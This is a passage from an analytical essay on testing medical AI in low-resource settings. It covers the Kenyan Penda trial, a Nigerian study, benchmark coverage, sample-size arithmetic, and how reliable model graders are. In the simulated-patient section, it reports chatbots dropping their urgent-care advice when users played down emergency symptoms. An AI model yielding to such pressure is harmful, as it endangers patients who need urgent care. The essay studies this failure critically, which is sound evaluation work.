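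| Fall in the failure rate | Patients needed in both arms together |
|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | About 7,000 |
| 2% to 1.5% | About 32,000 |
| 2% to 1.75% | About 140,000 |

Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. The planners aimed for 9,000 patients, which was enough to detect a halving of the failure rate. They chose that number partly to allow for patients they would lose track of. Bilal Mateen of PATH, the health organisation that sponsored the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. By this formula, a trial of that size could detect a fall from 2% to 1.75%.

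The failure rate without the tool was almost exactly the 2% the planners had assumed, although the trial's paper partly attributes the result to a lower rate than expected. The bigger problem was the hope that on-screen warnings would prevent half of all treatment failures. The result makes an effect that large unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. Only 31 patients died or were hospitalised, so the trial also couldn't rule out a rare but serious harm.

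### Nigerian health workers and the physicians who saw the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller results from the two Nigerian clinics where academic reviewers preferred plans written with a model's help but on-site physicians saw little improvement. Between January and May 2025, 21 community health extension workers assessed 660 patients in Kano. A physician then examined and treated each patient independently, so the model did not affect patients' care.

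The health workers liked the model's feedback on their plans and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, but the revised plans were no closer to the physicians' plans. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's decisions as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the ones that agreed with the physician. Having a human check a model's advice is therefore a weak safeguard if that person can't tell which advice is good.

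The researchers also tested patients for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection, so they had evidence that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for the other two conditions. They did not detect significantly more disease.

Missing facts explain only part of this. Giving the model the symptoms the physician had recorded improved its feedback but closed only a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

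Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support is not yet a public health priority in LMICs. Two private clinics are a narrow basis for that conclusion, especially since the health workers said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. But the study is the best evidence so far on the predictive validity of reviewing notes, and it suggests that favourable reviews can be a poor guide to care.

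Trials elsewhere cover different tasks. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot in China that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*). According to GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa*, PATH has also started a smaller trial in Nigeria that uses a toll-free hotline, which could reach health workers who have no electronic records.

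### Why better notes did not clearly help patients

In the Kenyan trial, as in the earlier Penda study, the tool improved the notes. Physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they rated a diagnosis or treatment plan as appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it. Treatment failures didn't clearly fall, which could have several explanations.

Most of the patients would probably have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions in primary care clear up without treatment. The earlier Penda study supports this. Its reviewers found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about 4% of the patients who answered the follow-up call said they weren't feeling better. The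 trial also excluded people who needed emergency treatment, for whom good advice might have mattered most. This is the best-supported explanation, although it mainly shows why a benefit would be hard to detect and doesn't establish that one exists.

Of 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed in the trial, officers followed the advice fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered about 92% of the alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but judged the officers' responses unjustified in 72% of cases.

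Encouragement from managers seems to help. In the earlier Penda study, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance, before managers began coaching officers and showing them how they compared with colleagues, and by 13% afterwards. The trial added no such incentives, which may be closer to how most clinics would use the tool but probably weakened any effect.

Officers in the control arm may also have learned from the tool before the trial. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so many of its officers had probably used AI Consult before. Korom and colleagues found that officers with the tool gradually made fewer mistakes even before it warned them. The share of their visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If officers kept those habits in the control arm, the two arms would have been more alike than planned.

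Penda's clinicians may have been too good to improve much, though reviewers' findings fit poorly with this explanation. The network audits its care, and an older system of fixed reminders had raised adherence to guidelines for some common conditions from 40% to over 90%. But Agweyu and colleagues' reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of officers' initial notes, and Korom and colleagues' reviewers found even more errors. Either there was plenty of room for improvement or the reviewers were too harsh, in which case the improvement in the notes also means less.

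Fourteen days is also too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure, which may prevent a stroke years later. If the tool had this delayed benefit, officers using it should have diagnosed or treated more people with the condition, but they did not. The odds ratio was 0.85 for a new diagnosis (0.67 to 1.08) and 0.68 for starting treatment (0.37 to 1.23). Other delayed benefits remain possible.

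Finally, the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. Correct use of antibiotics was no more common with the tool (odds ratio 0.86, 0.48 to 1.55), although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate improvement. Antibiotic costs were $0.15 lower per patient, more than the $0.04 spent on GPT-4o, but that $0.04 excludes software, training and support.

### What trials cannot keep up with

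The Kenyan trial was quick by medical standards but slow compared with the pace of model releases. PATH (2025) announced it in March 2025, and GeekWire reported that results were due by the end of that year, but they appeared in June 2026. The trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and by autumn 2026 Hisada and colleagues were testing GPT-6.1-Sol on Japanese consultations.

Repeating the trial for every model release is not realistic. At the trial's enrolment rate, a trial of 139,000 people would take more than three years, and developers would have replaced the model several times before it ended. A newer model might give better advice, but officers would still have to read and follow it.

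The results also come from Penda's clinics, which have laboratories, regular supplies, reliable digital records and managers who monitor care. A rural public clinic may make more errors that a model could catch, and so have more to gain, but it may also lack a computer to show the warning, oxygen for the infant or a specialist within reach.

The Penda trial tested GPT-4o together with its instructions, its alert thresholds and a design that returned advice within seconds. While developing the tool, Penda's staff found that clinicians ignored red alerts when there were too many, and changed the thresholds. The trial's result might not apply to another clinic that used the same model with different thresholds.

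## How many cases are enough, and what can be automated

The Penda trial needed more than 9,000 patients to test one model in one network of clinics. Written cases, patient records and recordings are much cheaper to reuse, so they are the only practical way to compare many models across countries, diseases and languages. Existing tests cover a small part of that range.

### What existing tests cover

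One of the newest tests is Med Evidence Bench (MEB), a Chinese test of 1,536 items that Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. The table compares it with the main tests from elsewhere.

| Test | Countries | Diseases | Languages | Input | Source of reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | United States | General medicine | English | Exam questions | Examiners |
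| AfriMed-QA | 16, chiefly African | 32 specialties | English | Exam and short questions | Medical-school staff and trainees |
| TRINDs | Places where each disease is common | 50 tropical and infectious diseases | English, some French | Invented patients | Health agencies' disease lists |
| EpiQAL | Not tied to a country | Neglected tropical diseases | English | Research papers | A model that read the papers |
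| HealMed | Mainly United States and Spain | General medicine | Nine | Typed questions | Original datasets |
| GlobMed | Several | General medicine | 20 | Typed questions | Original datasets |
| JHealthBench-L | Japan | General medicine | Japanese | Conversations | Physicians' criteria |
| HealthBench-BR | Brazil | Subjects of 178 guidelines | Portuguese | True-or-false statements | National guidelines |
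| MEB | China | General medicine | Chinese | Questions, laboratory reports | Physicians, mostly from Chinese guidelines |
| Rutunda and colleagues | Rwanda | Primary care | Kinyarwanda, English | Health workers' questions | None (doctors rate answers) |
| Mwaniki and colleagues | Kenya | Primary care | English | Nurses' cases | None (physicians rate answers) |
| Luebbert and colleagues | Nigeria | Viral or non-viral illness | English | Patient records | Laboratory tests |
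| Bassett and colleagues | South Africa | Hospital inpatients | English | Notes, results, scans | Pairs of specialists |
| Bhagwat and colleagues | United States | Skin disease | English | Photographs | Biopsies |
| AfriSpeech-MultiBench | Ten African countries | General medicine | African-accented English | Speech | Transcripts |

None of these tests combines a lower-resource language with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) counted the languages of 56 medical tests and found English in 45 and Chinese in 17. Arabic, Hindi, Portuguese and other widely spoken languages each appeared in two to six. GlobMed's 20 languages represent about 87% of the world's population, leaving out about a billion people.

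Good results in several languages can also come from a narrow choice of languages. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* reports that GPT-4o did about equally well in ten languages on 4,917 cases based on real patients. But each of those languages makes up at least about 1% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would do in Zulu or Hausa.

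Health AI tests cover diseases as unevenly as languages. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, sorted 18,707 consumer questions from six public tests, including HealthBench. Only 39 questions (0.21%) concerned malaria and 25 (0.13%) tuberculosis. The two diseases cause over 1.8 million deaths a year, about 3% of all deaths, so their share of deaths is roughly nine times their share of the questions.

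Death counts are a crude guide to what a test should contain, because people also ask about illnesses that rarely kill. The questions differ from the reasons people visit doctors, too. Chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States, while 5.5% of the questions were about managing them. Preventive care accounted for 23% of visits and 2.7% of questions.

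The choice of tests partly explains this. About a sixth of the questions come from two sets based on sleep and fitness trackers, which would not be expected to cover malaria. GPT-5.2 sorted the questions, and two physicians who checked 80 of them found 97% of its labels reasonable, which is an easier standard to meet than whether they would have chosen the same label.

Studies of AI already in clinical use also come mostly from richer countries. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, reviewed 171 such studies, mostly of systems that interpret scans and other diagnostic tests. Of the patient groups with a known location, 95.1% came from high- or upper-middle-income countries and none from a low-income country. The systems beat clinicians in the places where they were developed (82.9% versus 77.3%) but not elsewhere (74.1% versus 76.3%).

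Chen and colleagues suggest that AI may still perform about as well as clinicians for underrepresented patients. Their data can't establish this for lower-middle-income countries, where AI scored 76.7% and clinicians 82.2%. Only about eight studies came from those countries, so even a 5.5-point gap was not statistically significant.

Other reviews found similar gaps:

- In *Large language models in healthcare*, 78% of the studies came from North America and East Asia.
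- *Gender and racial bias unveiled* grouped 390 clinical AI studies by region, and its list has no category for Africa.
- Evans, in a newsletter, cites a 2024 review in which one of 159 clinical studies of AI took place in a low-income country, Mozambique.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose a test is to cover 50 diseases, five regions and ten languages. That makes 2,500 combinations, and 100 cases in each make 250,000. If a model gets 80% of the cases in one combination right, the 95% margin of error is

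1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.078, or about 8 points either way.

Halving that margin would take four times as many cases. Each JHealthBench-L case took an hour of physicians' time. At that rate, 250,000 cases would occupy 125 physicians for a year of 2,000 working hours.

Many of the combinations hardly occur, though. Few patients in Japan have sleeping sickness, and few in India speak Zulu. If each disease mattered in two of the five regions and each region used three of the ten languages, 300 combinations would remain. At 100 cases each, that would make 30,000 cases, still about twice the size of AfriMed-QA.

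Spreading a smaller test over many diseases leaves too few cases of each. MEB's 365 cases based on laboratory reports cover 53 conditions, with about seven cases per condition. Zhao and colleagues rightly treat the scores for individual conditions as descriptive only. The 39 malaria questions that Rajkomar and colleagues drew from six tests would give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points at 80% accuracy.

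### How pairing saves cases

A tester who wants to know whether accuracy falls between two languages doesn't need a separate set of cases for each. Putting the same cases to the model in both languages removes most of the variation in difficulty between cases. The number of pairs needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × c / d²

Here d is the fall in accuracy and c is the share of cases that the model gets right in one version and wrong in the other. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 mean the same as in the calculation for the Penda trial.

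Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% because 10% of answers change from right to wrong and 5% change from wrong to right. Then c is 0.15, d is 0.05, and the test needs about 470 pairs. With different cases in each language, it would need about 1,090 cases per language, or 2,180 in all.

| Cases whose result changes | Pairs needed to detect a 5-point fall |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 310 |
| 15% | About 470 |
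| 30% | About 940 |
| 35% | About 1,100 |

If a model's accuracy were 80% on one version and 75% on the other, and success on one were unrelated to success on the other, the result would change between versions in 35% of cases. Pairing would then reduce the number of cases to write but not the number of answers to grade. Random variation in a model's answers also increases c, so asking each question several times and averaging the results can reduce the number of pairs needed.

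Pairing measures how a change, such as translation, affects a model's results on the chosen cases. It doesn't show how accurate the model is on the illnesses found in a particular district. As with TRINDs, new variants of the same patient add little to an estimate of that accuracy.

### Common diseases and rare dangerous ones

To estimate how often a model would be right in a clinic, a tester can sample diseases in proportion to how often patients have them. But dangerous diseases may be rare, and a disease that affects 1% of patients would appear only about ten times in a sample of 1,000 cases.

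Oversampling fixes this. The tester includes extra cases of the rare disease, then weights each group by its true share of patients when calculating the overall score.

| Invented example | Share of patients | Accuracy | Cases if proportional (margin) | Cases if oversampled (margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild common illness | 90% | 85% | 900 (±2 points) | 600 (±3 points) |
| Serious common illness | 9% | 75% | 90 (±9) | 200 (±6) |
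| Rare dangerous illness | 1% | 50% | 10 (±31) | 200 (±7) |
| All patients, weighted | 100% | 84% | 1,000 (±2.3) | 1,000 (±2.6) |

Oversampling makes the overall estimate slightly less precise, but it makes the estimate for the dangerous disease precise enough to use. Without the weights, the overall estimate would be the plain average over the oversampled cases, 76%, which is well below the 84% that the clinic's patients would experience.

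Showing that dangerous mistakes are rare takes many cases, even if the test finds none. If a model makes such a mistake with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. A model that makes no dangerous mistakes in 100 cases could therefore still have a true rate of about 3%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 cases.

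Where cases are scarce, statisticians can borrow information from related groups:

pooled estimate = w × the group's own accuracy + (1 − w) × the average of related groups

The weight w is the variance of true accuracy between groups divided by the sum of that variance and the group's sampling variance. Suppose a model gets 60% of 20 cases right in one language and averages 80% in related ones, and that true accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points across these languages. The sampling variance, calculated at 80% accuracy, is 0.008, so w is 0.0064/(0.0064 + 0.008), or 0.44, and the pooled estimate is 71%. With 200 cases, w would be 0.89 and the estimate 62%.

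Pooling scores across languages can hide the failures that a regional test is meant to find. In HealMed, Qwen2.5 72B did far better in Thai than in Zulu, although both counted as lower-resource languages. Using its Thai score to support a small Zulu sample would have greatly overstated its performance in Zulu. Pooled scores should appear beside the unpooled ones, and a language with an unusual score needs more cases of its own.

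### Cases written by models

Models can write thousands of cases cheaply, but the cases are often flawed, as clinicians found with CPGBench. Translation adds errors. Ghosh and colleagues had physicians rate small samples of CLINIC's model-written questions, usually 25 questions per language. Average ratings were 4.90 for English, 4.65 for Arabic, 4.03 for Hausa, 3.45 for Somali and 3.41 for Swahili.

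Ghosh and colleagues consider these ratings generally high. I am more cautious about Swahili and Somali, because a model's low score in those languages could come from poor questions. Some raters may also have been stricter than others, since French averaged only 3.47.

MEB reversed these roles by having physicians write the cases and criteria and a model check them against about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and similar documents. The model flagged criteria with too little evidence or with evidence that didn't fit the patient, and physicians reviewed every finding. Each medical claim in a criterion links to a passage in a dated source, so when a guideline changes, the team can find the criteria that need revision. Fourteen clinicians produced 6,411 criteria this way.

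JHealthBench-L suggests a middle course, since its physicians accepted most of GPT-5.5's draft criteria but had to correct the priorities and structure themselves.

### Simulated patients

*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp chatbots with simulated patients who argued with the chatbots' advice, which a patient in a written case can't do. One chatbot covers children's hearing in South Africa, one coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, and one screens people in India for a lung rehabilitation programme.

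Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated the users. Each user had a persona, such as a Kenyan woman who can't afford brown rice and mixes Swahili with English, and a scenario, such as bleeding in pregnancy. The simulated users exchanged up to ten rounds of messages with a chatbot through its WhatsApp number, and the same model then graded the conversation.

The Kenyan rubric is a good example of local criteria. Advice fails if it recommends salmon, olive oil or quinoa as the main choices without offering local alternatives such as tilapia or *sukuma wiki*, a leafy green. Suggested exercise must be possible without a gym in a Kenyan city, and the chatbot must not tell a pregnant woman to lose weight.

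The simulations revealed a dangerous fault that single questions would not have shown. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but often backed down when the user played down the symptoms. One told a woman who was 18 weeks pregnant that light bleeding after sex was "usually not a problem". In the first tests in Kenya, the chatbot kept advising urgent care under such pressure in only two of nine scenarios. After the team changed the instructions and the software around the model, it did so in all nine.

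Some failures came from that software rather than from the language model. One Kenyan conversation ended when the user sent a polite reply, even though the chatbot had just raised a concern about her blood pressure after childbirth. Testing the model alone would not have found this failure.

The later scores probably overstate the improvement, because the team revised the chatbots after seeing where they failed and then tested them on many of the same scenarios. A fair final test needs scenarios that nobody used during development. In India, unsafe enrolments fell from 4 of 18 to 0 of 14, but 0 of 14 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%. In the South African meningitis case, the revised chatbot stopped reassuring the mother but still only advised visiting a clinic or pharmacy "soon", which is not good enough for suspected meningitis.

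Local staff compared the personas with samples of real conversations and asked for changes until they found them representative. This check is useful, but Mittal and colleagues give no measure of how closely simulated and real users matched. The persona of the woman with little money describes *sembe* as wheat flour, although in Kenya the word usually means refined maize flour, so the staff seem to have missed at least one local detail.

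The reference answers also depended on the judgment of very few clinicians. Two physiotherapists labelled the 43 Indian scenarios in advance, but a single clinician set the correct level of urgency in Kenya, and another did so in South Africa. When the Kenyan chatbot referred a case of vaginal bleeding for clinician review rather than emergency care, the evaluators called it one level too low and the clinical lead called it a miss. The study reports no rate of agreement between Claude's grades and clinicians' grades.

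### How well model graders agree with physicians

Other studies have measured that agreement using the F1 score, averaged over "met" and "not met" verdicts so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI search summaries, repeated HealthBench's check of its own grader.

| Test | Grader | Verdicts compared | Grader with physicians | Physicians with one another |
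|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 3,000 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| JHealthBench-L | Qwen3.8-27B | 997 | 0.851 | 0.756 |
| MEB, laboratory reports | gpt-oss-120b | 1,296 | 0.930 | 0.904 |

In all three, the grader agreed with physicians at least as well as physicians agreed with one another. This doesn't mean the grader is a better judge than a physician. In JHealthBench-L, the grader was compared with a settled consensus, while individual physicians were compared with one another.

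A grader can appear better than physicians without being more accurate if it is compared with their majority vote while they are compared with each other in pairs. Suppose every physician is right about 85% of the criteria, independently of the others. Two of them will agree on 74.5%, but a grader that is also right about 85% will agree with the majority vote of three physicians on about 81%. MEB's comparison is fairer because it compared each physician with the other two and had a fourth settle their disagreements.

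MEB's grader still disagreed with the physicians' majority on about 5.5% of the criteria. Agreement was highest for calculations (0.968) and lowest for whether an answer applied the evidence correctly to the patient (0.848), where physicians also agreed least with each other. All the graded answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and none were responses to the 852 written scenarios that make up nearly half of the available points.

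A grader that follows the rubric perfectly can still give a misleading score if the rubric is flawed. The ten systems tested in 2026 earned 97.5% to 99.7% on MEB's guideline questions but only 18% to 45% on its laboratory reports. Many of the points lost on the reports were for not naming a source, usually a Chinese guideline, though the prompt hadn't asked for one. A model could lose these points even if it interpreted the report correctly or relied on an equivalent international guideline.

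Longer answers also score higher. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for brief, ordinary and detailed replies, scores rose by about 5.8 points for every extra 1,000 characters. Some of the extra text was probably useful, so the increase isn't purely grader error. Adjusting for length left the ranking on laboratory reports unchanged but moved a different model into second place on the written scenarios.

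*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely between tasks, rubrics and models. High agreement can be misleading if nearly every answer deserves the same verdict. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites agreement of 68% to 99% on eight safety measures, but leaves open whether models can judge completeness as skilled clinicians do.

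### Graders in lower-resource languages

A grader that works in English may not work in Hausa. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how consistent LLM graders were across languages on general tasks, using Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of verdicts. GPT-4o was the most consistent, but its kappa was only 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 for grades. Extra training on multilingual data didn't reliably help.

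Studies often don't check whether an automated grader works in each language they test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes one study that relied on GPT-4's record in English and another that reported a single correlation for two languages combined, which could hide poor grading in one of them. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that testers must validate both the grader and its prompt in each language.

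The amount of text available in a language doesn't fully predict how well a model will grade answers in it. In HealMed, the concordance between GPT-5.5 and medical experts, where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese. The Japanese experts gave most answers high scores, and such low variation can lower concordance, but GPT-5.5's scores also differed from theirs by more than a point on over a third of the answers. The samples were small, and none covered Swahili or Zulu.

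Human ratings can be unreliable too. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), two people independently rated 128 clinical answers. They agreed on whether an answer was harmful in 82.8% of cases, but kappa was only 0.22, partly because one verdict was much more common than the other. Most of the disagreements were over unintelligible or evasive Hausa replies to emergencies, which one rater considered harmful and the other did not. A rubric should settle that question before anyone compares a model with the raters, and I think it should count a useless reply to an emergency as harmful.

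### When related models write, answer and grade

Automating one step is easier to justify than automating all of them. If related models write, filter and answer the cases and also grade the answers, they may all make the same mistake, and nothing in the process will reveal it.

In this invented example, a model writes 1,000 cases and gives 100 of them the wrong reference answer. Two models then take the test, one of which is closely related to the model that wrote the cases.

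| Invented example | Related model | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 900 sound cases | 765 | 765 |
| Matches the wrong reference on the other 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Gives the truly correct answer on those 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Measured accuracy | 83.5% | 77.5% |
| True accuracy | 78.5% | 84.5% |

The related model appears 6 points better when it is actually 6 points worse. A larger test written in the same way would only make the wrong result look more certain.

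Some of these links exist in real tests such as HealMed, where GPT-5.5 translated the Thai questions and graded the open answers in every language, and the closely related GPT-5.4 came first. GPT-5.4 may have been the best of the ten models, so its ranking doesn't prove favouritism. The experts' revisions guard against shared translation errors, but the grader could still give higher scores to answers written in a familiar style or worded like machine translation.

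Hisada and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B to grade 18 models, including itself. They regraded nine of the models with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The verdicts matched on 86% of the criteria, and the average effect of localisation was almost the same. Using another company's model is a sensible check, but models trained on much of the same text can still repeat the same misconception.

People can avoid this circularity in several ways. Laboratory results can supply reference answers that no model wrote. Where there are no laboratory results, local clinicians can write their own answers before seeing the model's, so that its answers don't influence theirs. Comparing simulated patient messages with real ones can show whether the simulated ones are too clear or too cooperative.

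For grading, clinicians can score a random sample of answers from every model in every language, without knowing which model wrote them. The tester can then correct the grader's average:

corrected average = grader's average on all answers + average of (clinicians' score − grader's score) on the sample

If clinicians' scores in one language average 0.5 points higher than the grader's, the correction adds 0.5 points to that language's average. Correcting each model separately also removes, on average, the grader's bias for or against particular models, although small samples make these corrections imprecise.

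These checks need far fewer people than writing the whole test by hand. If about 10% of the reference answers are wrong, a random sample of 400 estimates that share to within 3 percentage points, whether the test has 10,000 cases or 250,000. Repeating this in ten languages takes 4,000 checks. The samples show which languages have unreliable reference answers, but somebody still has to find and correct the faulty answers outside them.

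### Ten organisations building their own tests

Health organisations that already run AI tools have the real messages and local staff that these checks require. Endless Health and The Agency Fund have started a Health AI Benchmarking Initiative with ten of them. The ten include Penda Health and Jacaranda Health in Kenya, Armman and Myna Mahila in India, SameSame in South Africa, and the speech-recognition company Intron.

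Each organisation receives $20,000 for a 120-day project to collect data from its own services, define measures such as medical accuracy and reliable referral of emergencies, run the tests, and document its methods and their limits. The organisers plan to release the evaluation frameworks and results under open licences. Their announcement contains no results.

The grants are small for the amount of human checking involved. Rutunda and colleagues paid $9.17 per assessment in Rwanda. At that rate, $20,000 would pay for about 2,180 assessments, enough to rate 1,090 answers twice, with nothing left for collecting data or running models. Each organisation will also test tools that it uses or sells. The results would be more credible if clinicians from one organisation graded another's answers blind, provided they know the local language and health system.
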